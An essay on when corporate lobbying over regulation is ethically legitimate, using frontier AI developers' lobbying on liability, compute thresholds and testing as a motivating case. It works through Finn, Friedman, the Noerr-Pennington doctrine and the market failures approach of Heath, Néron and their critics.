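# When Is AI Industry Lobbying on Safety Regulation Legitimate?

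## What separates competing within the rules from competing to change them?

Corporate lobbying is a company's deliberate attempt to influence laws, regulations or how officials enforce them. Companies in almost every regulated industry lobby. Frontier developers, the firms that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, lobby over safety rules, including who pays when a model causes harm, which models a law covers and who has to test them. Business ethicists have few objections to a company competing hard for customers, but they disagree about whether it may try as hard to change the rules under which it and its rivals compete.

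Daniel Finn, who teaches economics and Christian ethics, uses ice hockey to illustrate the problem in his 2006 book *The Moral Ecology of Markets*. He imagines universities in the northern United States pressing the National Collegiate Athletic Association, which governs college sport, to make every hockey team practise outdoors on natural ice, though official games could still take place indoors. Northern universities dominated the sport before the artificial rink was invented, because natural ice lasts only briefly further south, and the new rule would restore that dominance. Finn says plainly that they would not be justified in seeking the rule, whether or not they had the votes to pass it.

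Nobody would say the same of a northern team that trained harder or recruited better players. Yet in both cases the northern teams want to win and the southern teams lose, so neither the winners' selfishness nor the harm to the losers can explain the difference. The effect on hockey explains it better. Training harder raises the standard of play, while the natural-ice rule helps northern teams win by leaving their opponents nowhere to practise, which makes the game worse for everyone who watches. The northern universities also can't offer a southern university any reason for the rule, because "we would win more often" is a reason only for them.

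Finn returned to this theme in 2013 in Commonweal, a Catholic magazine. At the 2012 Olympics, several badminton pairs were disqualified for losing matches on purpose, because the format would give the loser an easier opponent in the next round. Finn was as interested in the format as in the players. If the organisers had drawn the second-round pairings by lot after the first round, nobody would have gained by losing. In his view, good institutions steer self-interest towards the common good, and "only a concern for the common good" can justify changing the rules. That concern includes the well-being of businesses, but a firm that resists a rule solely because it would make business harder commits what he calls a category mistake.

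### Why anyone may compete at all

A baker who opens across the street from another bakery and undercuts its prices may ruin a family. Outside a market, deliberately taking a neighbour's living would be a serious wrong. People tolerate it in a market because competition tends to produce cheaper and better bread, whether or not the bakers care about that. But this depends on the rules. If a baker can win by putting chalk in the flour, the bakers still compete but the benefit disappears. Ruthless competition is therefore permissible only under rules that make it produce such benefits, and a firm that rewrites the rules so that its victories no longer produce them can no longer claim that permission.

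Economists describe the result they hope for as Pareto efficiency, a state in which no change can make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. Two schoolchildren who have traded lunches reach it when no further trade would please one without costing the other. It is a weak standard, since a very unequal distribution can meet it. A market failure is a situation in which competition falls short even of this and leaves an avoidable loss, and the textbooks give three main causes:

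- **Externalities** are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction and that its price does not reflect. A bar's late music costs the neighbours their sleep, and nobody adds the lost sleep to the price of a drink.
- **Unequal information** lets one side profit from what the other cannot check. A bottler can sell olive oil cut with hazelnut oil because most shoppers cannot taste the difference.
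- **Market power** lets a firm keep prices high because its customers have nowhere else to go, as with the only petrol station on a long desert road.

The philosopher Joseph Heath has built a theory of business ethics on this list. Under his market failures approach, firms may seek profit but not by exploiting such failures.

Rent-seeking means spending resources to gain income through political favour instead of production, as when taxi owners fund a campaign to stop the city from issuing new licences. Lobbying is much broader. A café owner who writes to her councillor to ask for tables on the pavement is lobbying, and it would be odd to think worse of her for it. Giving money to candidates is a separate activity with its own problems.

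### What Friedman left out

The best-known statement of what a company owes society takes the rules for granted. In *A Friedman doctrine*, the economist Milton Friedman (1970) argued that executives are employees of the shareholders and should make as much money for them as they can. But he said business should pursue profit only "so long as it stays within the rules of the game", by which he meant open and free competition without deception or fraud. He also referred to the basic rules of society, "both those embodied in law and those embodied in ethical custom".

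The condition covers how companies compete under the rules but doesn't address their efforts to change them. An executive who lobbies for a tariff could be inside the rules, because lobbying is legal, or outside them, because a tariff restricts open competition. The 1970 wording supports either reading, and its mention of ethical custom leaves room for an unwritten norm against seeking such favours.

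Friedman later chose the permissive reading. In a 1989 address to business economists, quoted in *Milton Friedman's 100th* (Bradley, 2012), he said he could not blame an executive for going to Washington to seek a tariff, since the executive was pursuing the stockholders' interest. He said an executive who believed in free trade should resign and find work that suited his principles. He blamed "the rest of us", the public that enacts tariffs and lets itself be exploited.

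*The Intellectual History of Milton Friedman's Criticism of Corporate Social Responsibility* (Smith, 2024) traces through Friedman's papers his lifelong suspicion that firms use government to suppress competition. Even so, Friedman wrote in one paper that he had "no complaint" about companies that used regulators for their own ends, if the public were "suckers enough" to provide the means.

Richard Wilcke objected in *The Independent Review* that Friedman's 1970 essay seems to excuse lobbying for special government favours, which works against the free market Friedman defended. Commenting on Bradley's post, Wilcke asked what would change the rules of the game if seeking tariffs, subsidies and licensing does not.

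Friedman's best defence is a division of labour in which firms look after profits and voters look after the rules, each doing the job it is fit for. But Friedman himself explained why voters look after the rules badly. *An Interview with Milton Friedman* (Roberts, 2014) transcribes a 2006 conversation in which he used American sugar quotas as an example. If one person in a hundred produces sugar, every dollar that the producers gain costs each of the other ninety-nine about a cent. The producers have every reason to lobby, while a household that loses five or ten dollars a year has no reason even to find out about the loss. Friedman called this ignorance rational. It is hard to blame the public for bad rules while also holding that it would be foolish to spend time preventing them.

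Friedman's 1970 essay contains a further reason to treat the two arenas differently, although he used it for another purpose. He wrote that the market rests on unanimity, because nobody has to take part in an exchange that does not benefit them, while politics rests on conformity, because people who lose the argument must comply anyway. A shopper who dislikes a company's product can choose not to buy it. If the company's proposal becomes law, people who dislike it cannot opt out, and the company does not get the feedback that disciplines it in the market. A company that lobbies is asking officials to bind people who have not agreed, and it needs a reason that those people could recognise.

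Martin Wolf, a British journalist who once agreed with Friedman, went further in ProMarket, arguing that corporations play by rules they "largely set themselves". This is probably too strong, or at least not proven, as a description of who wins in politics. According to BloombergQuint's *The Purpose of the Corporation Isn't Lobbying* (2018), decades of research on campaign donations and lobbying expenditure have not produced particularly strong conclusions about business influence. But the gap in Friedman's condition exists however often firms succeed. The northern universities would be wrong to try even if they were sure to lose the vote. Wolf would bar companies from funding campaigns but let them keep lobbying for their commercial interests, provided they disclose everything they do.

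### Legal permission and ethical legitimacy

In the United States, a company that lobbies for a self-serving rule is usually exercising a constitutional right. The First Amendment forbids Congress to abridge the right to petition the government for a redress of grievances. Nadler and Schulman explain in *Lobbying Ethics* that this protection is based on the assumptions that people should have a part in decisions that affect them and that advocacy for many causes improves those decisions.

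The Supreme Court extended this thinking to competition law in two cases that gave their names to the Noerr-Pennington doctrine. The first, decided in 1961, involved a group of railroads that had run a publicity campaign for laws restricting the trucking industry. Their publicity firm presented much of the material as the spontaneous opinion of independent groups, and the campaign helped persuade the governor of Pennsylvania to veto a bill allowing heavier trucks on the state's roads. The truckers sued under the Sherman Act, the main federal statute against restraints of trade, and lost. The Court held that the Act does not apply to joint efforts to influence the passage or enforcement of laws, even when the purpose is to destroy a competitor. The second case, in 1965, concerned large coal companies and a miners' union that had lobbied the Secretary of Labor, and it confirmed that the purpose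 makes no difference. Bribery remains a crime, and the immunity does not protect a sham, in which a firm uses the process itself to harm a competitor, for example by filing a string of baseless objections to a rival's permit, and does not care about the outcome.

The judges in the railroad case called the railroads' deception reprehensible but held that it was irrelevant under the Sherman Act. If courts punished people for petitioning with selfish motives, they would soon be punishing petitioning itself, and officials need to hear from the people a rule will affect, whatever their motives. These are good reasons for courts not to punish selfish petitioning, but they don't settle whether it is ethical. A company may have a right to ask for something it ought not to ask for, just as a newspaper may have a right to print a column that a decent editor would reject.

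Some defenders of lobbying compare it to arguing a case in court. A lawyer may argue one side as hard as the law allows, because another lawyer argues the other side and the truth tends to emerge. On this view, adversarial conduct may be as acceptable in politics as it is in a market. Nadler and Schulman report a reply from Thomas Reese, a Jesuit political scientist and former lobbyist, that a courtroom has two equally powerful attorneys and an impartial judge, whereas in a legislature the lobbyist often speaks for powerful interests and the public has no representative. The analogy may still roughly hold when well-funded opponents face each other over a bill, but it fails on sugar quotas, where only one side has lobbyists.

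### Aims and methods

People who complain about lobbying often don't distinguish what a company wants from how it tries to get it. *Lobbying and the responsible firm*, a review of research on the subject, calls these content and process. It considers content responsible when it promotes social good through public policy, and process responsible when it meets ethical standards acceptable to everyone involved.

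Lobbying is legitimate only if both its aim and its method are. The northern universities could publish accurate figures, argue in open session and win an honest vote, and still be wrong to seek the natural-ice rule. A chemical company that bribes an inspector to enforce a sound rule against dumping, on itself as well as on its rivals, has a good aim but a corrupt method.

A company's aim, in this sense, is the rule it tries to obtain or prevent, together with the effects it can foresee, and is distinct from its motive. If artificial rinks leaked a dangerous refrigerant, and the northern universities backed a rule against it partly because the rule would hurt their rivals, they might be hypocrites, but the rule would have a justification that a southern university could accept. Examining the rule is also more practical than trying to discover motives. Milton and Rose Friedman, in a passage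 that Bradley reprints, observed that legislators seldom adopt a measure they recognise as naked self-interest, so a special interest has to present its appeal as serving the general interest. A company's stated reasons are therefore weak evidence of anything, but anyone can examine what the rule would do.

The same test applies to a company that defends the existing rules. A southern university that fought to keep indoor practice would also be lobbying in its own interest, but it would still have a good reason.

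### Three rules for frontier developers

Most disputes over AI safety law concern liability, compute thresholds or mandatory testing, which burden developers in different ways. Liability requires a developer to compensate people its models harm, either only if it failed to take reasonable care (negligence) or even if it was careful (strict liability). A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. On its own, it requires little more than estimating the computation used and, under some laws, notifying a regulator. It matters mainly because it determines which developers carry the other duties. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), while California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at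 10²⁶. Mandatory testing requires a developer to evaluate its models or safety practices, or let outsiders do so, and usually to record or report the findings. A developer might welcome or dread any of these rules for reasons unrelated to safety. For example, a threshold just above the computation used to train its own models would exempt it from duties that its larger rivals must bear.

### When the player helps to write the rule

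The distinction is harder to draw for technical standards than for hockey's natural-ice rule, which obviously has no merit. Somebody has to decide how thick a cable must be or how to measure a model's ability to help an attacker, and the people who know most about it tend to work for the companies that will have to comply. A firm that sends its engineers to the committee is writing rules it will compete under. That isn't wrong in itself, because without such help most standards would be worse or would not exist.

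A 1988 Supreme Court case shows where such participation goes wrong. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, publishes an electrical code that many American states and cities adopt as law with little or no change. A maker of plastic conduit, the tubing that carries wires through walls, proposed that the code allow its product alongside steel. An expert panel approved the proposal, but the final vote belonged to the association's annual meeting. The steel conduit industry signed up 230 new members to attend and vote no, and the proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. The association's board concluded that the steel companies had circumvented its rules without violating them. The Court denied the companies Noerr-Pennington immunity because they had exercised decision-making power in a private body of market participants, which is more than petitioning a government.

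The steel makers argued that burning plastic gives off toxic fumes, which is a proper concern for a fire code. If they had put their evidence to the panel and accepted its judgement, they would have done nothing wrong, even though they would have been just as self-interested. They went wrong when they replaced the judgement of people who could weigh the evidence with the votes of people they had recruited for the purpose. Yet in Friedman's terms they had stayed within the rules of the game, at least as the board read them.

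Karthik Ramanna's book *Political Standards* describes a form of influence in accounting that is harder to see than packed meetings. According to BloombergQuint's summary of his view, the board that sets American accounting standards has allowed corporate and financial interests to game the rules. As with sugar, the gain from a favourable clause goes to a few firms, but accounting standards are dull and difficult, so the investors and taxpayers who lose out may not know that the clause exists. A company can then get its way by being the only expert taking part, without breaking or bending any procedure.

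A frontier developer that helps write a standard for testing dangerous capabilities will tend to propose the tests it already runs. Roberts, in his conversation with Friedman, mentioned regulations that firms favour because "they already comply with" them and their competitors do not, and a testing standard drafted by one developer could easily be another example. It could also be the best standard available, if that developer has thought hardest about the problem, so the overlap between its interest and its proposal doesn't show whether the proposal is good. Outsiders can ask whether the developer has published the evidence for each test, whether people without a stake in the outcome made the final choice, and whether an equally safe rival that uses different methods could meet the standard. The developer doesn't have to answer such questions when it competes in the market, where wanting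 to win is reason enough to cut a price or ship a better model. When it helps write a standard, it has to give a reason that would still hold if the standard favoured somebody else.

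## Is it wrong to lobby to keep a market failure in place?

Supporters of the market failures approach think a company may seek a rule that prevents an avoidable loss, because it can justify such a rule to its rivals and the public. They think it may not seek a rule that creates or prolongs such a loss, however much the company would gain. The theory began as an account of how firms should treat their customers and competitors. Four philosophers turned it into an account of lobbying over about thirty-five years.

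### How the argument reaches lobbying

Christopher McMahon took the first step in 1981, when he treated the conditions for an efficient market as rules of conduct for businesses. Economists can prove that a market reaches Pareto efficiency under ideal conditions they call perfect competition. Among other things, buyers and sellers know everything relevant about what they trade, nobody is powerful enough to set prices, new firms can enter freely, and no transaction harms outsiders. McMahon reasoned that if efficiency requires well-informed buyers, sellers should not lie about a product or package it deceptively, and should correct a customer's mistaken beliefs about it. If efficiency requires competition, rivals should not conspire to restrain trade. He called this code the implicit morality of the market. Anyone who defends markets by their results already has a reason to accept it, whatever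 else they believe about ethics.

Joseph Heath named his version in *A Market Failures Approach to Business Ethics* (2004) and developed it in a book, *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014). He thinks governments should correct market failures by law where they can. But law is imprecise, and policing some failures would cost more than the failures themselves. Where the law falls short, he wants firms to follow the spirit of the rules, as a good sportsman does when the referee isn't looking. Rauterberg (2016), reviewing the book in the *Michigan Law Review*, describes Heath's ideal managers as custodians of social efficiency. Most of Heath's instructions concern ordinary business, such as minimising harm to outsiders and not exploiting customers' ignorance, but two are political. Firms should not oppose regulation aimed at correcting market imperfections, and they should not seek tariffs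 or other protection from competition.

Wayne Norman added in 2011 that the principles that justify a regulation should also guide firms where no regulation exists. If harm to neighbours is a good reason to limit fumes by law, it is also a reason for a firm to cut its fumes before there is a law. Norman also argued that political conduct deserves particular attention, because a firm that changes a regulation affects its whole industry and can do more damage than a single rogue firm. Business people know how much policy matters. Reginald Jones, a former head of General Electric, reportedly said he could do more for the company by working on tax policy in Washington than by pricing refrigerators.

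Pierre-Yves Néron put these pieces together in 2016. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Competition allows firms to harm one another in ways that would be wrong elsewhere.
2. The justification for this permission is that competition tends to produce efficient results.
3. The permission therefore covers only ways of competing that tend to produce those results. Cutting prices is one, and dumping waste in a river to save money is not.
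4. It also covers only conduct within the market, where rules turn the rivalry into a public benefit.
5. A firm that lobbies is trying to change those rules, so it cannot rely on the permission.
6. If exploiting a market failure is wrong, then using politics to create one, or to stop the government from correcting one, is wrong too, and usually does more damage.

The philosopher Dominic Martin proposed the idea that the permission holds only inside a bounded contest, which he calls contained rivalry. Néron uses it against people who think the invisible hand also works in politics, so that companies may lobby for themselves as hard as they compete in the market. He illustrates the point with Finn's example of the northern hockey teams.

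Step 5 removes one excuse for selfish lobbying, but it doesn't show that selfish lobbying is wrong. Citizens often petition for their own interests, and they don't need an economic justification to do so. Néron accepts a presumption that companies may take part in politics, because people are free to associate and speak together and because legislators benefit from hearing many interests. The case against the company therefore depends on step 6. If a company justifies keeping its profits on the ground that competition benefits everyone, it destroys that justification when it lobbies to stop competition from doing so. This is a good argument against lobbying for market failures, but not against lobbying in general, and Néron doesn't claim otherwise.

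### Néron's two duties

Néron draws two duties from the argument. Companies must not use political influence to create or perpetuate market failures, and they must support rules that preserve the conditions for efficiency, including those that correct failures in their own industries. A company can meet the first duty by doing nothing, but the second is much more demanding, because it requires the company to spend time and money on laws that may reduce its profits, and Néron sets no limit on how much it must spend. The first duty follows fairly directly from the argument above, but the second needs a further premise, perhaps that a firm that profits from a market owes something towards its upkeep.

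Some of what the second duty requires is easy to accept. Néron thinks companies are obliged to provide information and expertise, because it would be ludicrous for governments to write regulations without extensive help from the organisations that must follow them. He also discusses fake olive oil. About a third of the European olive oil sold in Canada in 2006 and 2007 was adulterated, and honest producers who pressed for better monitoring and labelling would be acting responsibly. They would also make money by gaining the customers of cheats driven out of business. Néron has no objection to that, because his test concerns the rule's effects, not the producers' motives.

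Néron's position is therefore milder than that of Robert Reich, a former US labour secretary, who would have companies stay out of politics altogether. It also doesn't cover all corporate political activity. For example, Apple and Google financed groups that opposed Proposition 8, a 2008 ballot measure against gay marriage in California. Néron thinks this was permissible but admits that his theory barely applies to it, because the measure neither caused nor corrected a market failure.

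Néron's main example of wrongful lobbying is the Global Climate Coalition, a group of mainly American oil, coal and car businesses. It worked to discredit climate scientists, opposed policies to reduce greenhouse gas emissions and fought the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission limits for industrial countries. Emissions are a textbook externality. Néron condemns the coalition for damaging public deliberation, undermining equality between citizens and trying to keep a market failure in place. Only the last reason belongs to the market failures approach, and he thinks the same reasoning should lead companies to support laws that reduce emissions.

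The case is strong, but it involves two possible wrongs that should be judged separately. Attacking scientists to mislead the public would have been wrong even if the treaty had been bad. Opposing the treaty is harder to judge. A company that published honest figures could have argued that limits on industrial countries alone would move factories abroad without reducing emissions much. If that had been true, the company would have been opposing a treaty that failed to correct the externality. Whether its lobbying was wrong would then depend on what the treaty would have done, not just on the fact that emissions are an externality.

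### A rule that saves more than it costs, and one that doesn't

Suppose a paint factory discharges waste into a river. A proposed rule would make it install a filter that costs $10 million a year and saves people downstream $25 million a year in spoiled catches and water treatment. The rule would leave society $15 million a year better off, so a factory that blocks it saves itself $10 million by making others lose $25 million. If the waste were fairly harmless and the filter saved people downstream only $5 million a year, the rule would leave society $5 million a year worse off, and the factory would prevent that loss by blocking the rule.

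| | Cost to the factory | Loss spared to outsiders | Effect of the rule on society | Effect of blocking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful waste | 10 | 25 | gain of 15 | loses 15 |
| Mild waste | 10 | 5 | loss of 5 | prevents a loss of 5 |

The factory has the same motive and saves the same 10 in both cases, but its conduct differs because the rule differs. With the harmful waste, the factory keeps a market failure in place. With the mild waste, it keeps some pollution in place, but removing that pollution through this rule would waste more than it saved. Endörfer and Larue (2022) likewise point out in *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, a critical study of Heath's theory, that the most efficient amount of pollution in a river may be more than none. Heath's instruction not to oppose regulation "aimed at" correcting market imperfections is therefore too broad, because a rule can aim at a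 real problem and still do more harm than good.

The example also shows that "efficiency" has to mean something looser here than Pareto efficiency. With the harmful waste, the people downstream could pay the factory 12 to install the filter, leaving the factory 2 better off and themselves 13 better off. Since both sides would gain, the existing situation is not Pareto efficient. But thousands of people can't easily organise such a payment. The rule gets the filter installed without one, which leaves the factory 10 worse off. The rule is still efficient in the Kaldor-Hicks sense, because the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they do so.

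Jeffrey Moriarty, a business ethicist, observed in 2020 that McMahon and Heath talk about Pareto efficiency but mostly rely on this looser standard or on total welfare. Heath admits that literal Pareto improvements are "few and far between". This matters for lobbying because nearly every law makes somebody worse off. If new laws had to meet the strict standard, a company could defeat any law that made it worse off. The looser standard removes that veto, but companies can then no longer be told that the rule benefits everyone, including them.

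The filter example also shows why Néron wants companies to supply information and to be honest about it. The factory knows the cost of its filter better than any official does. If it tells legislators that the filter costs 30, a rule that would gain society 15 appears to lose 5, and well-meaning legislators will reject it. Because good regulation depends on accurate information, Néron would treat most corporate speech on policy as commercial speech and hold it to higher standards of truth than ordinary political argument. Any company that dislikes a safety rule, including a frontier AI developer, will be tempted to claim that the rule costs more than it saves. Sometimes the claim will be true, so outsiders need to see the figures to check it.

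### When the government causes the loss

Suppose a rival paint maker already has the filter for some unrelated reason, and lobbies for the rule in the mild-waste case to impose a cost of 10 on its competitor. If it succeeds, the resulting law makes society worse off by 5. It seems odd to call this a market failure, since the market was doing better before the government intervened.

In a 2013 commentary, *Moving Beyond Market Failure*, the Georgetown University philosopher Peter Jaworski objected that Heath had listed tariffs and quotas alongside cartels and the exploitation of customers' ignorance, as if they were all market failures. Jaworski (2014) argued at greater length, in *An Absurd Tax on our Fellow Citizens*, that economists normally name a failure after whoever caused it. When a wasteful tariff raises prices, the government caused the waste, so the tariff is a government failure.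 Jaworski wants Heath's theory to cover both kinds of failure explicitly, so that firms have a duty not to cause or contribute to either. He does not want to excuse companies that lobby for tariffs or quotas.

Heath uses the words differently. He distinguishes market exchanges from orders given inside an organisation, and he names a failure after the kind of transaction that goes wrong. If a quota makes sugar too expensive, that is a market failure on his usage, even though a government caused it, because the problem is in the sale of sugar. In his reply to Jaworski, he also states his central principle in a way that doesn't depend on the label. He says firms should avoid strategies that "run contrary to the point of the competition", and a company that gets a law passed to cripple its rivals is plainly using such a strategy.

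Heath and Jaworski therefore agree that seeking a wasteful tariff is wrong, and to that extent their dispute is about vocabulary. But Jaworski's vocabulary is better for judging lobbying, because a legislature always chooses between a market with some defects and a rule with some defects of its own. A theory that names only the market's defects makes it too easy to assume that every regulation is an improvement. If we count both kinds of defect, we can apply the same test to the factory that opposes the useless filter and the rival that supports it, and the factory passes that test.

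Jaworski also holds companies responsible for seeking wasteful favours, even though he classes such favours as a failure of government. A company might reply that preventing them is therefore the government's job, much as Friedman blamed the public for the tariffs that executives requested. Jaworski agrees that the officials who grant the favours bear the main responsibility, but he compares the company to a patient who pressures a doctor into prescribing painkillers. The patient does wrong even though the doctor should have refused. Executives cannot use their duty to shareholders as an excuse either. If it would be wrong for shareholders to seek the favour themselves, hiring somebody to seek it for them does not make it right.

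He starts from a stricter position than Néron. Because he thinks profit-seeking through politics may well be wasteful in general, he supports prohibiting it by default, with exceptions where it would benefit society. He warns that managers are biased judges of their own exceptions, and that money spent on influence is not spent on better products. The paint factory illustrates the second warning. It has reason to spend up to 10 to defeat the useless rule, although the rule would cost society only 5. If it spends 7 on advertising and lobbyists and defeats the rule, society is 2 worse off than if the factory had lost, assuming the campaign produced nothing else of value.

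### Whether the theory applies to imperfect markets

McMahon and Heath began with the conditions of perfect competition, which no real market meets. In *The Inapplicability of the Market-Failures Approach in a Non-Ideal World*, Steinberg (2017) argues that when some of these conditions fail, meeting as many of the others as possible does not produce the most efficient result available. Steinberg concludes that no substantive ethical guidance can be drawn from Heath's approach.

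The middle step comes from the theory of the second best, which Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published in 1956. Moriarty, who makes a similar objection, imagines a government that subsidises coal, oil and natural gas, so that people burn too much of them. In a perfect market, a subsidy for solar power would be a distortion. In this market, it might do more good than abolishing one of the existing subsidies, because it would offset all of them. A solar company that lobbied for it would break a rule against seeking special favours, but might benefit the public.

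McMahon accepted the limitation from the start, calling his code an ideal theory with "only indirect relevance" to most real business decisions. Heath also concedes that if even one tariff exists, adding another may be better than having as few as possible, but he denies that this makes the code useless. He starts from individual transactions. Every voluntary exchange makes both sides better off, and a firm that wastes such gains is a poor custodian of the resources it uses. The conditions of perfect competition then become rules of thumb about which profits are probably illegitimate, and condemning a particular practice requires examining its market.

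Moriarty replies that this rules out too little. When two firms fix a high price, the customers who still buy are better off than if they had bought nothing, since otherwise they would not have bought. So looking at individual exchanges can't show what is wrong with price-fixing. Heath could look instead at the losses to society as a whole, including the customers who went without, but that brings back the problem of the second best. Moriarty allows that firms that follow the rules of thumb might do more good on average than firms that follow any other rules, but says that Heath has given no evidence for this and that each rule would need its own.

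This objection succeeds against Heath's list as a set of fixed rules, because nobody can derive a flat ban on seeking subsidies or tariffs from a theorem about markets that do not exist. It is much weaker against the comparison in the paint factory case, which makes no reference to a perfect market and only compares what would happen on the actual river with and without the rule.

Under the theory of the second best, the comparison must include side effects. Suppose the filter for the harmful waste raises the price of paint, and customers switch to an unregulated producer whose waste does 20 of damage elsewhere. The rule costs the factory 10 and spares the people downstream 25, but it leaves society 5 worse off, so the factory may legitimately oppose it. A company has a reason to support a rule that corrects a market failure, but that reason is not always decisive.

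Moriarty considers a revision along these lines, in which firms should do whatever produces efficient results and follow the fixed rules only until research finds better ones. He complains that this would turn a distinctive theory into a "rather mundane" kind of consequentialism, the view that consequences determine what is right. The complaint has some force for a shop assistant, who can't work out the effects on the whole economy before each sale, but less for a lobbyist. Companies that argue over a bill already make claims about its consequences, and they usually have months to check them. Néron similarly says that the approach is meant to clarify what a public commitment to efficiency implies, not to direct managers' everyday decisions. Lobbying is closer to public policy than pricing is, so a standard designed for laws fits it better than it fits most of what companies do.

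### Too demanding, or not demanding enough

Even a sound duty may be too demanding. Heath admits that a firm that followed all his rules while its competitors ignored them would soon go out of business, and he calls some of the implications almost utopian. He replies that other people's wrongdoing does not cancel a firm's obligation, though competitive pressure may excuse the firm for failing to meet it.

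Refraining from lobbying is easier in this respect than most of what he discusses. A factory that installs an expensive filter on its own loses customers to factories that don't, but if it lets a filter rule pass for the whole industry, its domestic rivals have to pay for filters too. The duty becomes costly again when foreign producers escape the rule, or when rivals shape the rule against the factory while it stays silent. A company then has good reason to argue for an even-handed version of the rule, which Néron would allow. It has no similar reason to campaign against having any rule, unless the rule would do more harm than good.

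Endörfer and Larue are more worried about what companies would need to know. To pollute the river by exactly the right amount, the factory would have to know what every person downstream would accept as payment for a little more pollution. A market price could reveal this, but the market failure is that river pollution has no market. So if firms must act as though markets were perfect, they need information that only a perfect market could give them. If Heath instead requires only that exchanges benefit both sides, his theory allows a monopolist to overcharge, since her customers are still better off than if they had bought nothing. It also allows exchanges that badly harm someone else. Endörfer and Larue conclude that the theory is either too demanding or not demanding enough.

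They also doubt that ethics can take over where regulation fails, as Heath hopes it can. Some failures persist because firms are unwilling to behave well, and another appeal to their conscience is unlikely to help. Others persist because nobody has the information to correct them, so goodwill is not enough. They then argue that if the fully efficient result is out of reach, rules that get their authority from it have no moral force.

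That last step goes too far. The filter for the harmful waste would leave society 15 better off even if every other market in the country stayed as defective as before, which is reason enough not to block it. The worry about knowledge is more serious, but it is a smaller problem for a lobbyist than for a manager who must choose the perfect amount of pollution, because the lobbyist needs to know only whether a particular rule would do more good than harm. If the estimate of 25 were twice the true figure, the rule would still prevent 12.5 of harm at a cost of 10. But when honest estimates of the harm run from 5 to 25, the company can't tell whether the rule is worth having, so it can't follow the instruction to support efficient rules. This part of the objection holds, and it is likely to matter most for new technologies, whose harms nobody has had much chance to measure.

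Heath's more recent book, *Ethics for Capitalists* (2023), doesn't resolve how a company should lobby under uncertainty. It softens some of the duties, so that firms must refrain from harming outsiders or at least minimise the harm, and must exercise restraint when they have market power. But it places the relationship between firms and the state outside its scope, so guidance on lobbying has to come from his earlier work or from elsewhere.

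Endörfer and Larue offer their own repair, which would let firms make any deal that they believe benefits both sides, subject to two limits. Firms must not discriminate on grounds such as race or sex, and they must not exploit market failures that will foreseeably place serious and unjustifiable burdens on other people. Endörfer and Larue write about market conduct in general and do not work out what this means for lobbying, but it seems less demanding in some cases and more demanding in others. A company would no longer have to find the most efficient rule, but it would have to consider who bears the harm as well as the total. Suppose the 5 in the case of the mild waste is a rare poisoning that disables one child every few years. A company that adds up costs and benefits may oppose the filter. A company that must justify itself to the child's family has a much harder task, and it might have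 to accept the filter or find another way to prevent the poisoning. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether totals should ever decide such a case, as the market failures approach assumes they should.

### What efficiency leaves out

Competition can cause grave harm even when no market has failed. Endörfer and Larue imagine a perfectly competitive apple market in which a new blue variety becomes fashionable and the price of red apples collapses. Bob, who grows blue apples, prospers, while Ann, who grows red ones and has no savings, starves to death. Economists don't treat Ann's loss as a market failure, because it comes from a change in prices, which is how markets shift resources to what people want. The outcome is still efficient. Heath has said that his rules are "pretty much all there is to business ethics", at least for market transactions, but it is hard to see how that could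 be right if nothing in this case breaks them.

The political theorist Abraham Singer builds a broader objection on the same gap. He argues that markets can fail in justice as well as in efficiency, and that managers should avoid profiting from or worsening structural inequalities and injustices ("justice failures") as well as market failures. This could make lobbying against a rule either easier or harder to justify. Suppose a noise rule costs a factory 10, which it recovers by cutting the wages of its poorest workers, and the 25 the rule spares others goes mostly to wealthy homeowners through higher property values. The rule is efficient, so Néron's duties would require the factory to support it, while Singer's reasons might permit or even require the factory to resist. Suppose instead that a rule would spare only 5, but the 5 goes to a poor district that has taken in the city's waste for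 generations. The factory may oppose that rule on grounds of efficiency, but on Singer's view it has a reason not to.

Heath argues that efficiency and equality generally call for different institutions. Efficiency arguments appeal to mutual benefit, so people with very different ideas of justice can accept them, whereas every move towards equality takes something from somebody. He therefore wants markets to make the total as large as possible and the state to share it out. Economic theory gives him some support, with a proof that, under ideal conditions, a competitive market can reach any efficient distribution if the government first redistributes people's starting assets. Heath can add that managers are not accountable to the public and have no special insight into justice. Endörfer and Larue reply that once the state has taxed Bob enough to save Ann, Bob may be worse off than he was before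 the market expanded, so the promise of mutual benefit may be empty. *Between Market Failures and Justice Failures* (Blunden 2022), a response to Singer, treats the disagreement as one about trade-offs between efficiency and equality. A manager cannot work out from either the 10 or the 25 how much of one to give up for the other.

Heath's division of labour is plausible for a firm setting prices. A petrol station does not need a theory of justice to decide what to charge, because the tax system can help people who can't afford the petrol. The division is a much weaker defence of lobbying, because lobbyists try to influence the institution that is supposed to deal with justice. A company might support every efficient regulation in its industry and still lobby against the unemployment benefits that would have fed Ann, or against a fund to compensate people whom its products injure. Néron's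 duties do not clearly forbid this, since a transfer from the company to the injured may leave the total much as it was. But the company could no longer say that looking after the losers is the state's job, because it would be lobbying to stop the state from doing it.

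## What other standards could make lobbying legitimate or illegitimate?

People who think a company is wrong to lobby against a compensation fund need a standard other than efficiency. Philosophers and lawyers have proposed several. Some, like the market failures approach, depend on the rule the company wants. Others depend on how much power it uses to get the rule, or on whether the public can see what it is doing. Anyone defending one of these standards has to answer the case for corporate lobbying, which is stronger than its reputation suggests.

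### Why companies might be entitled to lobby

One defence of lobbying starts from freedom of association. Few people can get a legislator's attention alone, so a right to petition would be of little use if people could not exercise it together. Daniel Ostas (2007), in *The Law and Ethics of K Street*, describes how Alabama tried to make the civil rights organisation NAACP hand over its membership list. The NAACP argued that exposure could endanger its members, and the Supreme Court rejected the demand. If a company is also a group of people with a common interest, it seems to have the same claim to speak.

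But people joined the NAACP to speak up for civil rights. Most shareholders buy shares for the return, often through a pension fund that chose the shares for them, and they disagree about politics as much as anybody else. An investor in a chemical company wants it to make money, but she may not want it to get pollution limits repealed. Managers who lobby in her name are guessing at her views or ignoring them. The defence is strongest for a small firm whose owners agree on what to say. Even then, it shows only that the firm may speak and doesn't settle which policies it may ask for.

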